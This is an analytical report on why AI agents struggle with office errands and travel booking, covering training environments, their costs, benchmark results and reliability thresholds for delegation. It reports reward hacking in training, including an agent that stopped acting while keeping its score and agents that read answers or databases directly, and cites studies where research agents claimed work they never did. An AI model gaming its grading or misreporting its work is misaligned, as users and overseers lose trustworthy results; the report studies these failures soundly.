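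| Starting records | Seven logs of studio sessions, an email with the billing procedure, and a Slack message with exceptions | An invitation, a later email that moves the meeting, and the employer's travel rules |
| Request | Bill the sessions from the first half of March, reply to each producer and send a summary | Book a trip to a two-day meeting, not too expensive |
| Automatic marking | 22 checks on labels, replies and totals | The six requirements for a correct booking |

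One session log includes a request for €1,740 for 12 hours of work. According to the Slack message, this session has a special rate of €60 an hour, so the agent should bill €720. Two other logs fall outside the billing run, and the agent fails if it labels or replies to them.

Developers can use the environment in two ways. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a stronger model or a person does the task and the developers train their model to reproduce the actions in the successful runs. This requires only one successful run per task, but the trained model usually does somewhat worse than the model or person it imitates.

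In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so it can in principle surpass any teacher, but it has to succeed sometimes. If every attempt at a task fails, they all get the same score, and the scores don't show which actions were better. People at the labs told Barber and Denain that they want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once about 73% of the time in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98^64) and 92% of the time in 128.

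Long tasks are hard to learn when training gives credit only for fully correct attempts, because a weak model almost never makes one. The Accio Team recommends giving partial credit in training, so that the model can learn from an attempt in which it finds the right record but bills the wrong amount. Models should also learn faster once they start to succeed occasionally. That may be one reason scores on office tasks rose so quickly in 2026 after starting near zero, though nobody has shown this.

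### When the marking is wrong

A model trained by reinforcement learning gets better at whatever raises its score, even if that isn't the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Prime Intellect's *How Zapier Turned AutomationBench Into a Continuous Agent Improvement Loop* describes a case from a training run on Zapier's office tasks. The agent almost stopped sending commands to the applications, but its score stayed the same. It couldn't have been doing the work, so the scoring had to be faulty. Prime Intellect sells the software that Zapier used to spot the problem and presents the case as a success for that software.

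The Accio Team ran into several kinds of reward hacking. Some agents found the answers in public datasets. On one impossible task, an agent could bypass the broken tool and read the application's database directly. Other tasks required image analysis that the agent couldn't do, and the grading rewarded plausible made-up answers. In an audit of 4,352 runs, the team confirmed only four cases of reward hacking, all on the same task. The problem may be rare once developers have fixed the obvious faults, but a single faulty task can teach a model to cheat every time it comes up.

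An errand environment can also teach bad habits even when the model doesn't cheat. If the marking program checks the flight and the hotel but not the calendar, training doesn't reward the model for filling in the calendar. The person who writes the checks therefore needs to know the job well. Barber and Denain report that companies can find such experts fairly easily, but have much more trouble managing them and checking their work as the number of tasks grows.

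### What the practice material costs

According to Barber and Denain, a simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, while a detailed copy of a product like Slack can cost about $300,000. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. They cite an estimate by Mechanize, a maker of training environments, that labs spend about $2,400 on computing for each task.

At those prices, a travel environment with four simple sites and 500 tasks would cost between $1.4 million and $2.3 million, including the computing. That is a lot for a university, but OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion. Leading labs could easily afford such an environment, so the third premise is weak if it means that simulating errands was too expensive. However, cheap copies of websites are often too poor to use. One researcher complained that most people use AI to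 throw together a buggy website, which makes a great many environments useless.

Estimates of what labs spend on environments vary widely. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year on environments for coding and computer use, and expected labs' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If that meant $50 million a year, a fivefold increase would bring it to $250 million, a quarter of $1 billion. Wing VC invests in this market, so it has no obvious reason to underestimate the spending.

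The market has grown since then, and part of it now specialises in office work. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, reports that Halluminate sells finance environments to four leading American labs. The company says its revenue is running at tens of millions of dollars a year. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, describe two more companies that raised money for this purpose in July and October. Labs are evidently paying for practice at office work, but these figures don't show how much it improves their models.

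### 6,000 invented office tasks

AssetForge provides the clearest measurement of how much such practice can help. Liu, Tang and Chen, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, compared two ways of getting a language model to write training tasks. In the simpler one, the model receives a description of the task and has to create everything else, including the application set-up and the marking. AssetForge also gives the model a library of 61 ready-made components, such as record formats and types of check, so it can focus on the business rules.

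Every task then goes through the same inspection. A program confirms that a correct solution passes all the checks and that doing nothing fails. A language model then reviews whether the request, records and checks agree. The writer gets two chances to repair a rejected task. With AssetForge, 89% of tasks passed on the first attempt, compared with 69% for the simpler method.

Liu and colleagues used each method to make 6,000 training examples, with GLM-5.3 as writer, reviewer and teacher. They made another 6,000 with AssetForge and a different teacher, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They then trained a separate copy of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each set, using only supervised fine-tuning. With 35 billion parameters, the model is small by current standards. The main test was AutomationBench's 600 public tasks, marked strictly.

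| Test | Before training | Simpler method | AssetForge, GLM teacher | AssetForge, DeepSeek teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, public tasks | 9.33% | 30.33% | 41.17% | 41.17% |
| AppWorld, normal tasks | 59.5% | not given | 64.3% | 71.4% |
| AppWorld, harder tasks | 30.2% | not given | 34.8% | 39.1% |
| AppWorld, all three versions of a normal task | 35.7% | not given | 46.4% | 55.4% |

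The model's success rate on office tasks more than quadrupled. It rose in all six departments, with the largest gain in human resources (from 7% to 51% or 53%, depending on the teacher) and the smallest in customer support (from 7% to 30% or 25%).

The way the tasks were made mattered more than their number. With the simpler method, 1,500 examples raised the score to 24.5%, and 6,000 raised it only to 30.3%, or about three points per doubling. If that trend continued, the simpler method would need roughly 80,000 examples to match AssetForge's result with 6,000, though such a long extrapolation is only a rough guide.

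AssetForge's tasks were also longer and involved more applications (3.9 on average instead of 2.4). Its examples contained 38% more text in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the component library. But the extra text probably isn't the main reason for the difference of almost 11 points. If it helped only as much as 38% more examples would, it would add between one and two points.

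The gains on AppWorld's personal errands were smaller, but notable because Liu and colleagues built the training tasks for a different test. The last row of the table also measures consistency, since it counts a scenario only if the agent succeeds at all three versions of it. With the DeepSeek teacher, that score rose by 20 points while the ordinary success rate rose by 12, so the training made the agent more consistent as well as more capable. The choice of teacher made a large difference, however, and the less successful one raised the ordinary rate by only five points.

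### Did the model learn the work or the test?

AssetForge takes most of its components from AutomationBench, so its training tasks use the same imitation applications, commands and types of check as the test. Liu and colleagues looked for copied tasks in five ways, including shared records and similar wording, and found none. That rules out copied tasks as the explanation for higher scores, but a model can still learn how a benchmark's applications, commands and checks work without seeing the test tasks.

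The hint sheets written by Shepard and Salimans showed that much of the difficulty lies in knowing where to look and which command to use. A model trained on 6,000 examples in the same applications will have learned much of this, but some of that knowledge would not apply in an office with different software.

A business that uses the same few applications every day would benefit from an agent already trained on them, since even a new employee spends weeks learning the company's software. But someone who wants an agent for general errands can't count on the same gain.

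The public tasks are also easier than the secret ones Zapier uses for its official scores. Between them, Liu and colleagues and OpenAI report results on both sets for three general models.

| Model | Public tasks | Secret tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.3% | 26.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.8% | 18.1% |

If AssetForge's model lost as large a share of its score as these models did, it would complete roughly 16 to 22% of the secret tasks. It might do worse, because Shepard and Salimans added new kinds of obstacle to the secret set to catch models that could handle only familiar ones. The small model's 41.17% on public tasks therefore doesn't show that it performs as well as GPT-6 Astra, which scored 41.4% on the secret tasks.

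Even on the easier set, a 41% success rate is far from dependable. A business that gave the agent 20 such tasks a day would have to find and fix about 12 failures.

The nearest thing to an independent check comes from the Accio Team, which trained the same open model for general office work. It used reinforcement learning as well as 15,000 examples covering computer use, programming, long simulations and short workflows. The training material did not include AutomationBench's tasks, yet the team measured a rise in strict completion from 7.5% to 27.6%, and in the partial score from 39.4% to 69.1%.

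That is a gain of 20 points, compared with AssetForge's 32. This makes it unlikely that AssetForge's model learned only skills specific to the benchmark. About three-fifths of its improvement might be available without practising in the benchmark's own applications, but the two studies differ too much for that fraction to be reliable. For example, the Accio Team used more than twice as much training text, and some of its examples were also workflow automation.

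The last stage of the Accio Team's training, reinforcement learning on a single collection of tasks, had less encouraging results. It raised the model's score on the matching benchmark from 79.2% to 82.2%, but the model's score on AutomationBench fell from 29.0% to 27.6%. Although the drop is small enough to be chance, the extra training on one kind of office work produced no visible benefit on another.

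### General models improved over the same months

Models not trained on AssetForge's examples also got much better at these tasks. On the public tasks, DeepSeek's Flash model scored 37.7% in its July version and 54.8% in its September version. GLM rose from 29.5% to 48.7% between versions 5.2 and 5.3. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer relative of the model that Liu and colleagues trained, reached 35.8% without the 6,000 examples, so waiting for it would have given most of the benefit of training on them.

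The best score has also risen, from the 48.6% that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July to 79.3% now. Both scores are from its more lenient version of the test, which counts the objectives an agent meets without breaking any rules.

General models may be improving because of specialised data, so their progress doesn't show that such data is unnecessary. OpenAI attributes Astra's professional skills partly to "targeted training for professional environments", but doesn't describe the training. Shepard and Salimans published their 600 public tasks in a form that other developers can use for reinforcement learning, and Zapier recommends partial credit as a training signal. Labs don't usually publish what they trained on, so outsiders can't tell how far the improvement in general models counts for or against the data explanation.

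AssetForge's results also depend on general models, which it used as teachers. The teachers scored 48.7% and 54.8% on the public tasks, and the student closed 70 to 80% of the gap between its starting score and theirs. This is an inexpensive way to transfer a skill from a large model to a small one. The results can't show whether specialised data would improve the best models, because those models have no better teacher to copy and would have to improve through reinforcement learning or human examples.

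### Practice at travel and on screens

Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning directly to travel, and Cheng and colleagues describe two such systems. DeepTravel scores plans at several levels and has the model retry tasks it failed. TourPlanner compares several candidate plans and makes the reward depend on meeting the trip's constraints. Trained planners like these have helped close most of the gap on older tests of whether a plan is workable.

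The data explanation predicts this progress, since a program can easily check whether a plan fits a budget and opening hours. But the progress is in planning for one traveller with a single goal. Cheng and colleagues know of no training method for group trips, where the agent also has to settle conflicts between travellers and still does badly. Planning also doesn't require the agent to get through a checkout page, as booking does.

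The evidence for on-screen tasks is more indirect. Hu and colleagues improved a small model's results on desktop tasks with recovery training, but the training targeted one specific weakness, and the model still left most tasks unfinished. The Accio Team lists work in browsers and with images among its model's remaining weaknesses. That model practised mostly with files, commands and program interfaces, and skill with these apparently doesn't carry over to using software on a screen.

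Training agents to use websites is harder and more expensive than training them to use program interfaces. Developers can simulate a program interface with a database and a set of rules. A copy of an airline's website also needs menus, pop-ups and a date picker that behave like the real ones, and the airline may redesign them after the model has finished training.

### Turning a successful run into a fixed workflow

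Another approach leaves the model unchanged and saves the procedure. Once an agent has done a task successfully several times, software can turn the records of those runs into a fixed workflow that repeats the task with little or no help from the model.

In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the records of successful runs and write programs for three kinds of AppWorld task. One is a request to move the wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier and turn the others off. The program calls a model wherever the procedure needs a small choice, such as whether the user wants the alarm earlier or later. The program for deleting old songs needed no such calls.

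The workflows completed all 30 test errands, and the original agent completed 29. The agent's one failure was trivial, since it set the alarms correctly but gave an answer where the task expected none. A typical workflow run took 0.6 seconds instead of the agent's 46 and cost 98 times less. Thirty errands are too few to show that the workflows are more reliable, as García-Carrasco and colleagues point out, because an agent with a true success rate of 90% could have got all 30 right by luck.

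A workflow repays the cost of building it after 31 to 50 runs, but that cost was only 6 to 13 cents with the cheap model in the study. For most users, consistency would be the better reason to build one. A program does the same thing every time, so a workflow written to check the inbox for a second email won't skip that step, whereas an agent might.

This approach also has a serious limit. The test used only types of request that had appeared in the successful runs, with new data. When the software learned from a single run, it treated details of that request as fixed parts of the procedure, so the alarm workflow completed only four of its ten test errands and the song workflow two. Three runs fixed this, but only because the requests varied in so few ways.

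García-Carrasco and colleagues describe several related systems that handle the unexpected more carefully. TraceCompiler does not create a workflow if the records leave an irreversible action unclear. PreAct works on screens and replays a run 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent. At each step it checks that the screen looks as it should, and it returns control to the agent if it doesn't.

A person who flies to the same office every month could use such a workflow for most of the booking, but a first trip to Lisbon has no earlier booking to replay. Training is more useful there because what a model learns can carry over to requests nobody anticipated. A company could sensibly use both, with workflows for recurring tasks and a trained agent for the rest.

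### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could check whether specialised training teaches a model to do the work or only to pass the test by training three copies of the same model on equal amounts of different practice material. They would then test each copy on AutomationBench and on a second set of equally hard tasks in applications that none of the copies had seen. The second test would need its own commands and grading method.

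| Practice material | Expected if the model learns the work | Expected if it learns the test |
|---|---|---|
| Hard errands in AutomationBench's applications | Better on both tests | Better on AutomationBench only |
| The same errands in other applications | Better on both tests | Better on neither |
| Simple errands in AutomationBench's applications | Better on neither | Better on AutomationBench only |

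The third copy would learn the commands without learning to search for hidden rules or resist misleading records. If it gained nearly as much on AutomationBench as the first copy, most of AssetForge's improvement would probably come from familiarity with the software. Both kinds of learning probably contribute, and comparing the gains would show roughly how much each does.

Liu and colleagues already have most of what they would need to run simpler tests. They could rename all the commands in AutomationBench and test their trained model again. They could also give the hint sheets to both the trained and untrained models. If the trained model's advantage then largely disappeared, that would mean training had mainly taught it what the sheets contain. Running the model on Zapier's secret tasks would be easier still, but it would only test whether the model can handle new obstacles, because those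 tasks use the same applications and commands.

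## What the gap implies for delegation and for judging AI progress

Better training may raise agents' success rates, but a traveller deciding whether to use an agent needs to know what rate is high enough. That depends little on how difficult the task is and mostly on how much a success saves, how much harm a failure does and how easily the traveller can check the work.

### How often the agent has to be right

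Suppose that having an agent book the Lisbon trip saves the traveller $20 worth of time, and that a wrong booking costs $400. If the agent gets one trip in 20 wrong, errors cost an average of $20 per trip, which cancels the saving. Delegation is therefore worthwhile only if the agent books more than 95% of trips correctly.

Reviewing the agent's plans lowers that threshold. Suppose the traveller spends $5 worth of time reviewing each plan before the agent pays, catches 80% of the errors, and has the agent correct them at no further cost. The saving falls to $15, but only a fifth of the errors get through, so the average loss per error falls to $80. Delegation is then worthwhile if the agent's success rate before review is above 81% (1 − 15/80).

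In general, if S is the saving, L the loss from an error, c the cost of the check and d the share of errors it catches, delegation pays when the success rate is above 1 − (S − c) / ((1 − d) × L). Small changes to the arrangement can move the threshold a long way:

| Arrangement | Saving per trip | Average loss per error | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $20 | $400 | 95% |
| $5 check that catches 80% of errors | $15 | $80 | 81% |
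| Same check, but the traveller rebooks the bad trips by hand | $15 | $96 | 84% |
| No check, but changing the ticket costs only $60 | $20 | $60 | 67% |
| Check that takes as long as booking the trip | $0 | any | never pays |

The best agent on the imitation travel sites from November completed about 58% of its tasks. At that rate, the traveller would lose an average of $149 per trip without the check and $19 with it. The check would have to catch about 91% of errors for the traveller to break even.

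But those tests used strict completion, and many of the failures they count would cost the traveller little. If only one error in four cost $400 and the rest cost nothing, the same agent with the same check would leave the traveller about $7 better off per trip. Benchmarks rarely report how much each failure would have cost, though that cost can matter more than several points of accuracy.

The agent's own fee can matter too. Artificial Analysis paid $0.17 per attempt to have GPT-6.1 Terra do short office tasks in a browser, which is too little to change these calculations. But in June, the best agent on *OSWorld 2.0* cost about $72 per attempt. At that price, delegating a task to save $20 would not be worthwhile even if the agent never failed.

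A traveller also can't easily tell whether an agent is above the threshold. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 59 trips right in a row (0.95^59), so someone would need roughly that many flawless bookings to be fairly confident that the true rate is above 95%. A travel office could run such a trial in a few weeks, but most individuals would need years, and the agent would have changed by then.

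### Assisting a person and replacing one

A programming agent can be worth using at a much lower success rate. Suppose good code from the agent saves a programmer $200 of work, and reviewing each result takes $40 of the programmer's time. If the code is bad, the programmer throws it away and saves nothing. If the review catches every error, the agent pays for itself above a 20% success rate. If one in ten bad results slips through and does $2,000 of damage, the threshold rises to 58%, still far below 95%.

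The errand needs the more reliable agent because it offers a small saving and risks a large loss. It's also awkward to check, because a thorough check would mean doing much of the errand again. If the traveller's time is worth $40 an hour, the $5 check lasts seven and a half minutes, which is long enough to compare the flight with the calendar but perhaps not to search the inbox for an email that moved the meeting.

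In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra of METR, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that the consequences of errors explain much of where agents work well and where they don't. He found OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports, more useful than a shopping agent, because a poor report doesn't spend anyone's money.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton draw a related distinction between augmentation, where an agent assists a person, and automation, where it acts in the person's place. They accept lower reliability for augmentation because someone reviews the output. Some variation can help, since a writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be useless. For automation, they treat reliability as a precondition and consider 90% success with unpredictable failures unacceptable.

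Reviewing an agent's plan reduces the risk of delegating only to the extent that the review catches mistakes. A traveller who approves every plan without reading it has automated the booking, however the product is described.

Narayanan put the limits of automation more strongly in a keynote to machine-learning researchers, which he published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter he writes with Sayash Kapoor. He said that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and acting without a person involved.

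The Lisbon traveller can give up any one of the three. They can sacrifice automation by approving the payment themselves, or generality by using a fixed workflow for a trip that recurs every month. A changeable ticket lowers the stakes, but it uses up the saving if it costs over $20 more than the cheapest fare.

### Reliability as a separate property

Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have to engineer reliability directly, because a better average doesn't automatically make an agent's failures rarer on repeated attempts, easier to predict or less harmful. They suspect this is one reason agents have changed the labour market so slowly. One of their more speculative proposals is an agent that explores different strategies during development but follows a single fixed plan once people depend on it.

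Their best evidence is Princeton's measurements, in which consistency across repeated attempts improved much more slowly than accuracy.

Higher accuracy alone might be enough for some tasks. A traveller who requires 95% success would gladly use an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, even if the remaining failures were completely random. But the Princeton group argues that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being an issue, and that agents based on language models aren't on track to get there.

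By the break-even formula, 99.9% is the right threshold when an error costs 1,000 times the saving, or $20,000 on an errand that saves $20. An agent that pays a company's suppliers could easily make a mistake that large. Few mistakes in booking a trip to Lisbon could cost that much, so the objection mostly holds for ordinary errands.

Narayanan would change his mind if an agent could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it triple-checked everything and so was too slow and expensive to sell. When Cotra described such an agent, he said it would be "super convincing", since he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. The best agent on *OSWorld 2.0* in June was expensive enough to fit that description but not nearly reliable enough.

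By November 2026, the emphasis had shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) said they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. They cite their own trial, in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading agents.

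Errands don't fit neatly on either side of that divide. A program can verify all of Zapier's office errands, yet agents fail many of them. A check that runs afterwards helps developers train an agent, but it doesn't help the agent notice a mistake while it is working.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, has argued since 2025 that agents mainly lack the ability to learn from their work. In a June 2025 post for the podcast, he said that Claude 4 Opus could rewrite his automatic transcripts, but that he still hired a person because the model couldn't improve over time or learn his preferences.

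Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that labs' spending is indirect evidence that they are not close to a model that learns as people do. He noted that a supply chain of companies was building practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. Teaching these skills in advance would make little sense, he argued, if such a model were near.

Others thought the problem was easier. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that learning from experience is less difficult than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, but Patel evidently hasn't seen one with a few weeks of the year left.

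Patel explains the failures at errands themselves differently. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), he argues that computer use has progressed slowly, even though it's easy to verify whether an online order went through, because a task also has to be "grindable". This means that many copies of a model can practise it in parallel from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each get an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising its checkout. Patel expects better imitations of websites to fix this, and thinks computer use "may soon be solved".

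Learning on the job would still matter for work such as building a business or winning court cases, where results take months and nobody can replay the attempt. Patel also points out that labs use 30 to 50% of their computing power to serve users. This currently does little to improve the model, although users' work would reveal its mistakes.

He now expects AI to overcome this limit much sooner. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he predicts that automated AI research will produce systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. In his latest statement, from November 24, he still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence (Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). It can solve Millennium Prize problems, a set of hard mathematical questions, but "it can't be my video editor".

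The inability to learn on the job explains the video editor case better than the Lisbon trip. A temporary worker could book the trip competently on the first morning, and most benchmark errands supply everything the agent needs, so a lack of learning can't account for those failures. Learning would matter more once agents can pass such tests, because a traveller would still have reason to prefer an assistant who remembers last year's complaints about early flights.

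### Priorities and data

A more optimistic view is that agents are bad at errands because developers worked on other things first, and that the gap is closing as developers turn to office work. Douglas and others argued in 2025 that data on white-collar tasks would be easy enough to collect for AI to automate them within five years. Patel replied that if AI progress stalled, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, even with more data.

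The optimists' best evidence is how fast agents have improved. The top scores on Zapier's office errands rose quickly during 2026, and small models that researchers trained on such work also improved quickly.

It's less certain that practice in simulated offices carries over to real ones. Narayanan told Cotra that agents can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to learn inside real organisations. That takes time, and customers may not want to test an AI travel agent while its bugs are being fixed. He said that convincing simulations, or strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, would count against his view. The rising scores are suggestive, but the tests are simulations too. Results from live bookings over the same months would be better evidence, but United's ban has made them harder to collect.

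Even if agents improve quickly, they may take a while to reach 95% success. The failure rate on Zapier's errands roughly halved in eight months, from 90% to at least 42%, and would have to halve about three more times to reach 5%. At the same pace, that would happen around autumn 2028. This is a crude extrapolation from two points. Zapier also made its tasks difficult on purpose, so agents may well reach 95% on ordinary errands sooner.

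### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could hardly be given "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". This became known as Moravec's paradox. Many AI researchers state it more broadly, saying that tasks easy for people are hard for machines and vice versa.

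Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so the human brain does both very well and without apparent effort. Abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". He argued that people find it hard because they are bad at it, and that machines won't necessarily be bad at it too.

Travel planning has become a popular example of this gap. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from February 2025, opens with a quip by Jack Morris that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan him a weekend in Boston. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the hypothesis in November 2026, while reliable travel planning is still some way off.

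Some of the evidence on agents does fit Moravec's original claim about perception. Misreading the screen caused most of the errors in Artificial Analysis' office tasks, and a moving pop-up that a person could easily close stopped some agents from booking a hotel.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), Narayanan rejects the paradox. He says that nobody has ever tested it and that the apparent pattern comes from which tasks researchers choose to discuss. Thousands of tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting, so they mostly discuss the tasks on which people and machines differ. Anyone who looks only at those will find that the tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa.

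He also thinks the paradox is a poor predictor of progress. Computer vision was a standard example of a problem easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning transformed the field around 2012.

The same selection affects the evidence about errands. A failed booking makes a better story than 50 office tasks done perfectly, and some benchmark designers discarded the errands that agents found easy. *OSWorld 2.0* found that tasks people considered easy often stayed hard for agents. This shows only that difficulty for people differs from difficulty for agents, not that one is the reverse of the other.

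The evolutionary explanation of the paradox fits errands particularly badly. Filing expenses claims is too recent a task for evolution to have shaped. Agents working through program interfaces, with no screen to look at, still failed most of Zapier's errands until this autumn, and clumsy clicking caused only a small share of the decisive mistakes on long desktop tasks. A defender could reply that errands rely on older abilities, such as keeping track of a goal or guessing what somebody wants. That may be true, but it stretches the paradox to cover almost anything people do without effort.

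The term "jagged frontier" describes the same unevenness, but it means only that the boundary between what AI can and can't do is irregular, not that the tasks easiest for people are the hardest for AI. Narayanan uses the idea to argue that as AI takes over some tasks in a job, the job shifts towards the tasks AI still can't do.

### From failed errands to weak general ability

If an agent spends 20 minutes on a date picker, that is poor evidence that the model isn't very intelligent or that AI progress is mostly hype. The failure may come from the harness or the website, or the agent may just not have been told where to find the right record.

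A weakness in one kind of work also doesn't set a fixed limit on what AI can do in another. Ord has argued that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or find profound new fields of enquiry. Patel accepts this but points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours without that ability.

An observer who judged AI by its travel bookings would also have missed its effect on AI research. According to Patel, METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

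Failure at routine tasks is better evidence that AI lacks "general ability" if the term means breadth. A system that can't reliably book a trip can't do everything an office worker can, however good it is at number theory. Even one such weakness is therefore a fair objection to the claim that today's agents could replace office staff outright. It is much weaker evidence of how capable the same models are at their best, or how soon they will improve at the tasks they fail.

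High benchmark scores need similar caution. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out that a benchmark task must be precisely specified and automatically verifiable, and that developers can optimise for anything that precise. An agent may then do much better on the benchmark than on messier work of the same kind.

### From solved theorems to safe delegation

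The opposite mistake is to assume a model can be trusted with a credit card because it can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The first version had 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. People can believe the result without trusting Claude because an invalid step would fail the check.

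In the break-even formula, a check like this catches every error, so a wrong attempt costs only the computing. A system that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts can therefore still be worth running on an important problem. When an agent books airline tickets, by contrast, each wrong attempt can cost $400.

Agents do far worse at research when nothing checks each step. In a test described in *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at American national laboratories contributed unpublished ideas for following up existing papers, and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine leading agents each wrote 15 papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 (84%) failed an integrity check. Most often, the paper claimed work that the agent had never done, or its numbers contradicted the recorded evidence.

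Meeting every condition is a strict standard, so the zero doesn't show how close the papers came. The integrity failures are harder to excuse, because an agent doesn't need to be good at plasma physics to know whether it ran an experiment.

Owen and Bye (2026) found a similar result in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, they asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI can't yet automate such research, "but it will claim otherwise".

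Both tests involve work that few people could do, so the difficulty of a task is a poor guide to whether an agent's report on it can be trusted. The same agent may produce a theorem that needs no trust and a travel confirmation that the user should check carefully. Before delegating a task, users would do better to ask who or what will catch a mistake, and whether that will happen before the money is spent.
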